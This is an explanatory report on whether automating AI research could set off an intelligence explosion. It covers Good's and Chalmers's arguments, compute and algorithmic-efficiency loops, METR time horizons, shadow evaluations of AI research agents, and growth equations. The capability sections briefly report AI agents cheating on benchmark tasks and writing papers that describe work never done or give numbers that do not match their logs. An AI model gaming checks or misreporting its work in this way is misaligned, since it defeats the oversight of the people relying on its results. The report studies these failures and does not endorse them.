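# Preconditions and obstacles to an intelligence explosion

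## The argument for an intelligence explosion and what it assumes

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in machine intelligence, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones at an increasing pace. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define it as AI speeding up AI progress so much that years of advances happen in months or less. This report uses that definition, but some authors use the term for something stricter.

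The phrase goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He needed only two more sentences to conclude that it would set off an explosion and be the last invention people ever had to make. Written out, the steps are these:

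1. Some machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine can design better machines than any human can.
4. Humans designed the machine itself, so it can design one better than itself.
5. The better machine is a better designer too, and the steps repeat.
6. So machine intelligence explodes and leaves human intelligence far behind.

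Good wrote down the first three and the last. The philosopher David Chalmers added the fourth in *The Singularity* (2010). Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the repetition in the fifth is only implicit in Good's text.

Steps 1 to 5 don't specify how long anything takes. Suppose each machine takes twice as long to build its successor as it took to be built, so that the first four generations take one, two, four and eight years. Every machine outdoes its maker and every premise holds, yet fifteen years produce only four generations. An explosion therefore requires assumptions that Good did not state. Each improvement must reduce the time and effort needed for the next one by enough to offset the work getting harder. No essential input, such as chips, data or human judgement, can run short. And no one who could stop the process can choose to do so. In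 *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) dispute Good's word "unquestionably", arguing that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or a bottleneck interrupts the loop.

Good had recognized some of this himself. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he considered a ceiling on machine intelligence that would leave people with excellent tools for retrieving information and little else, though he thought there was probably no such ceiling. He also worried that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for instance by growing larger. An editor of the volume added a note that some scientific problems might take even a very good artificial intelligence a very long time. Good guessed 1978 in the essay, and in 1965 he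 expected the machine before 2000. Both dates were wrong, but they bear only on his first premise.

### Chalmers's version

Chalmers restated the argument as three premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He defines "AI" as a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" as one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is as far above that person in intelligence as that person is above a mouse. The premises are that there will be AI, that if there is AI there will soon be AI+, and that if there is AI+ there will soon be AI++. Each assumes that no disaster, ban or lack of interest gets in the way. "Soon" means within decades, so the conclusion that there will be AI++ could come true even if progress never speeds up enough to fit years of work into months.

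The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Whole brain emulation, which means running a functional copy of a particular brain as software, might not lead to AI+ by itself, because improving the emulation only makes it a closer copy of that brain. Machine learning, the method behind today's systems, is more promising because engineers can keep improving the learning algorithm.

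The argument depends most on the step from AI+ to AI++, which Chalmers proves by mathematical induction. If the first AI+ is AI₁, and every AIₙ creates an AIₙ₊₁ that is more intelligent by at least some fixed ratio, then the chain never ends and eventually passes any multiple of human intelligence. At a 10% gain per generation, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. The logic is valid, but it is an open question whether every AIₙ can create such a successor. To support this premise, Chalmers needs what he calls a proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

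He also shows how the thesis could fail. A 10% gain might lead to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine would still be better than its maker, but if the halving continued forever, the total gain would be about 21%.

Chalmers defends the thesis by observing that modest differences between human designers seem to produce enormous differences in what they design. His example is Alan Turing, who gave the world the computer, whereas an average person would have designed nothing important. This is fair evidence, but only about a single step. The thesis must also hold at the fortieth generation, after thirty-nine earlier designers have made the easy improvements, and Turing's example doesn't show that it does. Chalmers himself ranks diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious of the obstacles in the structure of intelligence itself.

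The argument also depends on what "10% more intelligent" means. As Chalmers admits, an argument that succeeds on one scale of intelligence can fail on a logarithmic version of the same scale. He avoids the problem by replacing intelligence with two abilities: one that can be used to increase itself, such as programming, and another that people care about and that rises with the first. But the assumption that the two rise together also needs defending, since programming ability might grow explosively while medicine improves slowly. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar distinction between "narrow" capabilities that help to improve algorithms and "broad" ones that matter to the economy, and their equations allow the narrow kind to accelerate without the broad.

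### Four claims under one name

A good deal of confusion comes from running together four claims of very different strength.

The weakest is that a feedback loop exists, so that a system's output helps improve the system. Many technologies have this property. Better computer chips, for example, run better chip-design software, but people don't call that an explosion. Recursive self-improvement, in Ord's broad sense, is a loop of this kind, in which AI helps make better AI. It counts even if humans still do nearly all the work and the gains soon fizzle out. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise describes it as a process that could become explosive, without claiming that it will. According to Cunningham and colleagues, however, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement.

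Full automation of AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces new AI systems, is a second, separate claim. Cunningham and colleagues consider AI R&D fully automated when AI can make technological improvements on its own at least as well as human researchers, for the same cost. Companies might still employ people at that point. Full automation would end the scarcity of human labour but leave other inputs as scarce as before, so progress could still slow every year even in a laboratory with no human researchers.

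The third claim is self-sustaining acceleration: progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. This one has an exact test. Let *A* stand for the efficiency of AI algorithms and d*A*/d*t* for the speed at which it improves. Now raise *A* by 1%, hold the outside inputs fixed, and let *E* be the percentage by which d*A*/d*t* rises. In Cunningham and colleagues' basic model,

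*E* = (direct effect of *A* on further discoveries) + (effect of *A* on AI capabilities × effect of AI capabilities on discoveries).

If *E* is below one, the growth rate falls as *A* rises. If *E* is exactly one, growth is exponential at a constant rate, and if it is above one, growth accelerates. Full automation matters only insofar as it raises the last term in the formula. The formula also doesn't include any particular level of intelligence, so Good's first premise looks like the wrong trigger. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) places the onset where the whole R&D system crosses a stability threshold, regardless of how intelligent the AI is. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) cautions that gains over a limited number of rounds need not add up to sustained acceleration.

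The strongest claim is that growth reaches infinity in finite time. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff gave the classic example in 1985. Suppose AI systems do the work of doubling computer speeds, and the first doubling takes them two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + …, is four years, by which time there have been infinitely many doublings. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for growth of this kind. Ord shows that growth can accelerate without reaching infinity in finite time. If d*A*/d*t* equals *A* log *A*, for example, growth eventually overtakes every exponential, but *A* is still finite at any given time. He is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The models are useful if they fit a large part of the growth, so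 proving that infinity is physically impossible does not refute an explosion in the ordinary sense.

The years-into-months definition requires more than acceleration. If a growth rate rose from 100% a year to 101% over a decade, progress would be accelerating, but hardly anyone would notice. Chan and colleagues treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for a software-driven explosion, which may be slightly too strong. If automation enlarged the research workforce a thousandfold almost at once, a few months might bring several years' worth of progress before the pace slowed again.

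### Compute, efficiency and the two loops

AI companies use computing power, or compute, in three main ways. Training compute makes a model, inference compute runs it, and experiment compute tests research ideas. Final training runs get most of the attention, but Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that they took only 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went to uses such as experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Three companies are a small sample, and the estimates have wide error bars, but not wide enough to make final training runs the larger share.

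Inference compute limits how many AI researchers a company could run. Chan and colleagues roughly estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a day. That would be equivalent to a workforce of 20 million researchers, though the estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. It assumes that expert-level systems would need no more compute to run than today's. If they needed a hundred times as much, the workforce would be a hundred times smaller.

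Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. The research group Epoch AI, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimates that the training compute required for a given capability falls about sixfold each year, so efficiency doubles roughly every four and a half months. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. At Epoch's estimated rate, a company that bought no new chips for a year could train as though it had six times as many. But estimates vary widely, and those that Cunningham and colleagues collect range from 1.5-fold a year for small-scale pretraining (the first and broadest phase of training) to tenfold for the entire training process. They also report that the training needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which is only about 2.5-fold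 a year.

There are two main feedback loops. In the software loop, AI systems find better algorithms, data and code, and the same chips then run more or better AI researchers. In the hardware loop, AI systems help to design better chips or make more of them, and the additional compute trains and runs stronger AI. The software loop is much faster because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas new hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. A software intelligence explosion would run on the software loop alone, with a fixed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues concentrate on this version. It would be faster but constrained by compute, because the growing AI workforce and all its experiments would have to share the same chips.

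### Four frictions

Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, list four frictions that work against the loop.

The first friction is diminishing returns. In computer hardware, farming and drug development, maintaining a steady rate of progress has required more and more researchers as the easy discoveries ran out, and additional researchers often duplicate one another's work. This is Chalmers's dwindling series again. Economists measure how much progress additional research produces with a single number, the returns to research effort. The second friction is limited compute and data, since a vast automated workforce does not bring with it the chips for its experiments or the material to train on. The third is tasks that resist automation, because the loop may move only as fast as humans can do them. The fourth is slow processes. A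 frontier training run can take three months or more, and adding researchers does not by itself shorten it.

On balance, Chan and colleagues think automated research could overcome all four frictions, though they call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. They have estimates from historical data for diminishing returns, but the findings on compute point in both directions, the constraint from data varies by field, the case on hard-to-automate tasks is indirect, and they report no direct evidence on slow processes. Their optimism about the mechanism therefore depends heavily on the evidence about diminishing returns.

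The next sections examine each of these frictions, starting with the abilities an AI needs before it can enter the loop. They then cover hardware, nanotechnology that might build products atom by atom, and the order in which such technologies arrive. Finally, they consider the assumption that nobody chooses to stop, the one missing premise that is not on Chan and colleagues' list of frictions.

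## The abilities an AI needs before it can improve AI

The feedback loop could start with a much less capable system than Good's machine, which had to beat every human at every intellectual activity. A system that could do everything an AI company's researchers do, and nothing else, would be enough, even if it could not follow a conversation in a noisy room. So whether an explosion needs general AI depends on how much of general intelligence AI research uses.

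Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no agreed definition. The most detailed attempt, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), defines it as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. The paper takes its list of ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence based on a century of test results, and adapts psychologists' tests to machines. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

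| Ability | What the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From decoding words to writing well | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and updating text, sound and images | 2% | 4% |
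| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without making things up | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Simple tasks done quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The published scores stop at GPT-5, which is more than a year behind the best models of December 2026. Even an up-to-date total would be a poor guide to whether a system can do AI research. A system could lose twenty points on hearing and speed without losing much that a researcher needs, while a zero for storing new memories might severely limit it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the definition leaves the weights, the adaptation of human tests and the rule for adding up the results to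 whoever applies it. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score measures core cognition and leaves out specialized know-how, and they don't offer it as a forecast of automation.

Other definitions lead to different conclusions about whether AGI already exists. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* explains that Google DeepMind calls an AI "competent AGI" once it outperforms half of skilled people across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The company's 2025 update placed existing systems one level lower, at "emerging". In September 2026, the consultancy Forrester applied its own criteria to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and concluded the opposite in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Because the label depends so much on the definition, it is more useful to break an AI researcher's job into parts and examine each one.

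### Writing code and running experiments

AI has taken over more of the coding than of any other part of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Code is only part of what researchers produce, so a better measure may be the share of R&D work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

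The best-known measure of such skills is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The nonprofit METR, which tests AI systems, describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For tasks without reliable human times it uses estimates. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In the usual form of that curve, the probability of success on a task that takes a human time *t* is

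*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. For an 80% chance of success the task must be shorter by a factor of 4^(1/*b*), so if *b* is 1, a model with an eight-hour horizon at 50% has only a two-hour horizon at 80%.

An eight-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. It doesn't mean that the AI can replace an employee for a day, because METR's human times come from people who are new to the project, and its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring. The chance of success also varies widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at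 a third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) estimates that horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023 (confidence interval 107 to 161 days), or grown about sevenfold a year. From 2024 onwards, the doubling time is 89 days. GPT-4 managed tasks of about four minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 managed tasks of over five hours. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, which led Cotra to write *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR then measured an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

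The warning is justified, because the interval around the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those. Agents also cheat, and according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours as illegitimate.

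The trend is more robust than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Equal multiples of human time may not be equally hard for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) estimated from data how difficulty for AI rises with human time. He found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the growth in time horizons in 2023 and 2024 was therefore easy. But this can't explain the pace since then. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025 and Opus 4.5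 had 320 minutes nine months later, a doubling about every 113 days in the range where difficulty rises steeply.

A forum post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that the pace would drop again in 2026 or 2027. It argued that much of the recent gain came from rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeds, and that this expansion must slow once the training takes up a sizeable share of a company's compute. METR's latest update doesn't report such a drop. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in November. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did worse on tasks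 that call for judgement than on code.

### Choosing what to test

Researchers call the ability to pick promising questions and experiments "research taste". METR tested one form of it by asking models to design new evaluations of AI. Its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a more thorough test, which it calls a shadow evaluation. Researchers who had submitted two papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, agreed to share their research questions before the papers were public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data that no longer resembles its training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, graphics chips and access to the open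 web to answer each question. The original researchers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. The agent couldn't look up the answers because the original papers weren't yet public, and the graders had spent months on the same problems.

Both papers failed clearly, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments without human help, although nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that they would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. Their opening hypotheses even resembled the authors' own. But they tested those hypotheses on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, gave up on them when the results were weak, and wrote up the weak results as findings. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded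 that no such signal could, which its grader called "a huge leap".

The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of themselves that saw only the finished paper. In fifteen rounds, this self-review never recommended acceptance. It found many of the faults that the human graders found later, along with many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI can judge research better than it can do it, AI companies might be able to use AI reviewers to train AI researchers. They also point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive.

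Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI predicts more accurately than experts which research ideas will work. This is compatible with the previous result, because comparing ideas that someone else has laid out is a different skill from noticing early that one's own project isn't making progress.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software produced nearly all the same failures, so a quirk of the set-up is less likely to explain them. But the models are already old. Kirgis and colleagues planned further runs with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, and since their paper appeared in August, companies have released Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

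Two of those newer models took part in a larger test in the natural sciences. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collected 15 unpublished follow-up projects from scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, and the conditions that a good paper on each would have to meet. Nine agents wrote a paper on every project. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, which was a severe standard, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that did not match its own logs. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, against 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 for Opus 5.5. However, GPT-6 Astra also judged the papers, including its own, so its higher score may not reflect progress. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant misrepresentation in the papers they studied, so dishonest reporting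 is not inevitable in AI research.

In both of these tests, humans supplied the question. When agents choose their own, other AIs judge the results to be sound but not very original. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) had two models review five such papers. The models gave the papers 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness, but 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. In 19 of 20 reviews, they thought a reader could partly predict the main answer from the study's design.

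### Staying on course and learning from experience

A research project takes weeks or months, and much of the skill lies in using that time well. The two agents in the shadow evaluations used it badly. One set aside 42 hours to explore different approaches but settled on a method after five. Both abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, though they could see the balance and had been told to use it. Both of their papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which alone would have led to rejection.

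Lee and colleagues set no time limit, but their agents still tended to stop before the paper was complete, so the experimenters relaunched them up to five times. Even then, the average paper took only about 14 hours. So the immediate difficulty on open-ended projects is more that agents decide too early that they are done than that they lose track of the work after many days. An open question has no fixed target, such as a test that a program must pass, to make it obvious when the work isn't finished.

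Human researchers also get better at their job by doing it. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while it works, so anything it learns has to go into its notes or into the limited amount of text it can read at once. This is why Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for long-term memory storage. Models have become much better at learning within a single session. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, earlier models scored about 1%. Forrester reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organizers' software and 99.9% with OpenAI's own, which gave it a better memory. It wrote itself new programming tools in the middle of a game, but it lost what it had learned when the run ended.

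An AI system's inability to keep what it learns from a project probably delays the feedback loop more than it blocks it. A company can save the records of a thousand finished projects and train its next model on them, so that model might retain the lessons. Human laboratories pass on experience in much the same way when people leave, though most people stay for longer than one project.

### From superhuman coder to superhuman researcher

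These abilities are developing at different speeds, and the best-known forecast of an intelligence explosion, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), relies on that difference. The first milestone in its scenario is a superhuman coder, an AI that does any programming task as well as an AI company's best engineers, but faster and more cheaply. Experiments then go much faster, although people still choose most of them. The faster research leads to a superhuman AI researcher, which also matches the best humans at deciding what to try. AI then does the research that leads to superintelligence. The scenario places every step from full coding automation onwards in 2027, which Kokotajlo and colleagues considered the most likely year, although their median estimates were somewhat later.

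Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has since defined its milestones by what a company would choose. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say an Automated Coder exists when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They admit that nobody knows which time horizon this corresponds to, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when a company would prefer an all-AI research staff to the world's best human team working without AI.

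*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario, and by July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised this to about 75%. In August, Kokotajlo still put only a 50% chance on a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. METR then estimated how much AI was accelerating progress at Anthropic. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the milestone would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Forecasts moved this far in three months largely because of METR's estimate, so they could move back again.

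The step from coder to researcher is the weakest in the sequence. The scenario assumes that research taste will follow once coding is fast, but in the shadow evaluations, agents that could do all the engineering still produced bad research. Before releasing Claude Opus 5, Anthropic likewise judged that the model was "not close to substituting" for the company's research scientists and engineers.

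Many AI researchers expect AI to progress gradually from coding assistant to autonomous scientist. It would first speed up human researchers, then handle parts of a project under human direction, and finally run whole research cycles. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 researchers at universities and at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Seventeen of them described this path. One company researcher thought that a model which is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D". The interviewees disagreed about what would happen after AI could run whole research cycles, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at the leading companies.

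Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities to themselves, mostly to protect a competitive advantage or because compute is scarce. If they are right, outsiders will be slow to learn which abilities AI has acquired. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some of whom they found by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement. The interviewees don't represent all AI researchers, because those who agreed to talk had probably thought about the subject more than most and may take it more seriously.

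### Narrow and broad capability

Taste may matter less than the shadow evaluations suggest. Much AI research consists of improving a number that a computer can check, such as how quickly a model trains, and agents have already beaten human experts at some of this. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which agents sped up the training of a small language model beyond the human baseline, and others in which agents found better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. They say they don't know how much progress at the frontier comes from such hill-climbing and how much from open-ended research. If most of it comes from hill-climbing, AI may already have the main ability the loop requires.

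AI could then quickly get better at improving AI while lagging at much else. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as a split between narrow and broad capabilities. In their model, the feedback loop depends on how strongly better algorithms raise narrow ability. Broad ability can lag because other things, such as suitable data, may limit it more. They also consider a narrower case, in which AI becomes superb at certain kinds of optimization but not at every kind of algorithmic improvement. In that case, the loop stalls when the problems that suit the AI run out.

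The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), is a good measure of the broad kind. AI agents attempt freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, in fields such as architecture, video and game development, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were both at about 21%.

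So broad ability has improved along with coding, and an explosion confined to AI research looks less likely than it did a year earlier. But the best model still falls short on most of the projects, and the index covers only work that a freelancer can do on a computer for a client who has already decided what they want. It excludes managing people, running a laboratory and choosing a goal.

### A few insights or many parts

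Would an AI that excelled at AI research soon excel at everything? The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated a closely related question on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008, and neither has persuaded the other.

Yudkowsky thinks that general intelligence rests on a fairly small number of deep insights, and that whoever finds them, human or machine, gets a mind that can work on almost any problem. His main evidence is human evolution. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he points out that our brains are only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and that evolution had just a few million years to rework them, yet humans build spacecraft and chimpanzees don't. He infers that the difference in design must be modest compared with the difference in results.

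Hanson thinks a mind is good at many things because it has many good parts. In *Is The City-ularity Near?* (2010) he compares minds to cities. Some cities work much better than others, but no grand theory of cities would let a planner double the quality of all their parts at once. Builders improve them street by street, because the parts all depend on one another. He attributes much of the human lead over chimpanzees to culture. Our ancestors became able to copy one another's discoveries and accumulate them over generations, so he credits the spacecraft to civilization rather than to individual brainpower. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano adds that evolution was never selecting apes for their technology, so a sudden jump in it is no surprise, whereas AI developers try to make every generation as useful as they can.

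If Yudkowsky is right, narrow ability should turn into broad ability quickly, because an AI that is superhuman at AI research could find the missing insights and apply them in every field. On Hanson's view, it would have to learn medicine, law and engineering one at a time, each with its own data and practice.

Language models provide some evidence for both Yudkowsky's and Hanson's views. In Yudkowsky's favour, a single recipe, predicting text and then practising on tasks, produced systems that write programs, translate poetry and prove theorems, without anyone having to build those skills separately. But the recipe needed a vast amount of human culture to learn from, and progress came through years of expensive improvements at several competing companies, which is closer to what Hanson expected. Progress has also been uneven, which favours Hanson too. Reinforcement learning has brought large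 gains in code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but the judgement that research requires has not kept up, so if one key insight underlies all of these abilities, current training methods have not captured it.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC tests, raised a more radical objection in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that there is no general intelligence to amplify, because every mind is specialized for its own body and surroundings. A human brain in an octopus, for example, would probably not even keep the animal alive. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. He also argued that most human intelligence is stored outside the brain, in language, tools and institutions, so a better brain alone would achieve little. He noted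 that people with extraordinarily high IQs mostly lead ordinary lives.

*A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Yudkowsky, 2017) argues that the no-free-lunch theorem is true but irrelevant, because it averages over every logically possible world. Almost all of those worlds are pure noise, but ours has a great deal of order, so a mind that is good at finding order will do well in most situations that actually occur. Humans, for example, evolved to survive on the savannah and have still walked on the Moon. Yudkowsky accepts that surroundings limit what a mind can do, but argues that the brain matters too, since a chimpanzee brought up at a university would not become a physicist.

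The theorem gives Chollet little support, but his point that a system's abilities depend on its surroundings has held up well. Some of the evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test he devised, where GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when only the software around the model changed. That dependence is less of an obstacle to the software loop, because the surroundings that matter to an AI researcher are code, chips and the records of past experiments, and AI systems already work inside the companies that have them. These systems can improve the code themselves, but it is harder to add chips and run more experiments.

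## Whether better AI outruns harder research problems

Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if the AI workforce grows faster than the work each further improvement requires, and slows down if it doesn't.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses a toy example to show how progress could either slow or accelerate. A company has enough chips to run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and it takes two papers to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, those doublings last 3 months and 4.5 months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings last 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on,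 and infinitely many of them fit into eight months. Since the workforce doubles every round, progress accelerates as long as each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last.

### The condition for acceleration

Economists usually describe this race with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = δ *L*^λ *A*^(1−β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, in this case the algorithmic efficiency of AI, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it improves. *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that sets how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ, which is at most one, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β, which is greater than zero, represents ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the research team stays the same size,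 the percentage rate of improvement falls by about 30% each time *A* doubles.

With a fixed number of researchers, then, growth always slows. Jones's explanation for the long rise of technology was that the number of researchers had grown too. AI researchers can multiply much faster than people. If AI does all the research, the amount of labour is the compute that runs it multiplied by its efficiency, so *L* = *C* · *A*. With *C* fixed, the equation becomes

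d*A*/d*t* = δ *C*^λ *A*^(1+λ−β).

Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). It rises with *A* if λ is greater than β, which is the same as *r* = λ/β being greater than one. Here *r* is the returns to research effort, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Ord instead uses *r* for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Both versions equal one when λ = β, but they generally differ otherwise.

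The table shows what happens if λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes three months.

| *r* | β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.11 times | 50 months | No limit |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | The same | 30 months | No limit |
| 1.2 | 0.50 | 0.93 times | 22 months | 45 months |
| 1.9 | 0.32 | 0.82 times | 14 months | 17 months |

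An explosion and a fizzle can look similar at first. In the first year, efficiency doubles about four and a half times if *r* is 1.2 and about three and a half times if it is 0.8. Progress also accelerates slowly at first when *r* is only slightly above one. At 1.2, efficiency has to improve about a thousandfold before the pace of progress doubles.

Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and there were no other obstacles, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. On the table's assumptions, a tenfold rise takes 15 months if *r* is 1.9 but 40 months if it is 1.2.

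### What the equation leaves out

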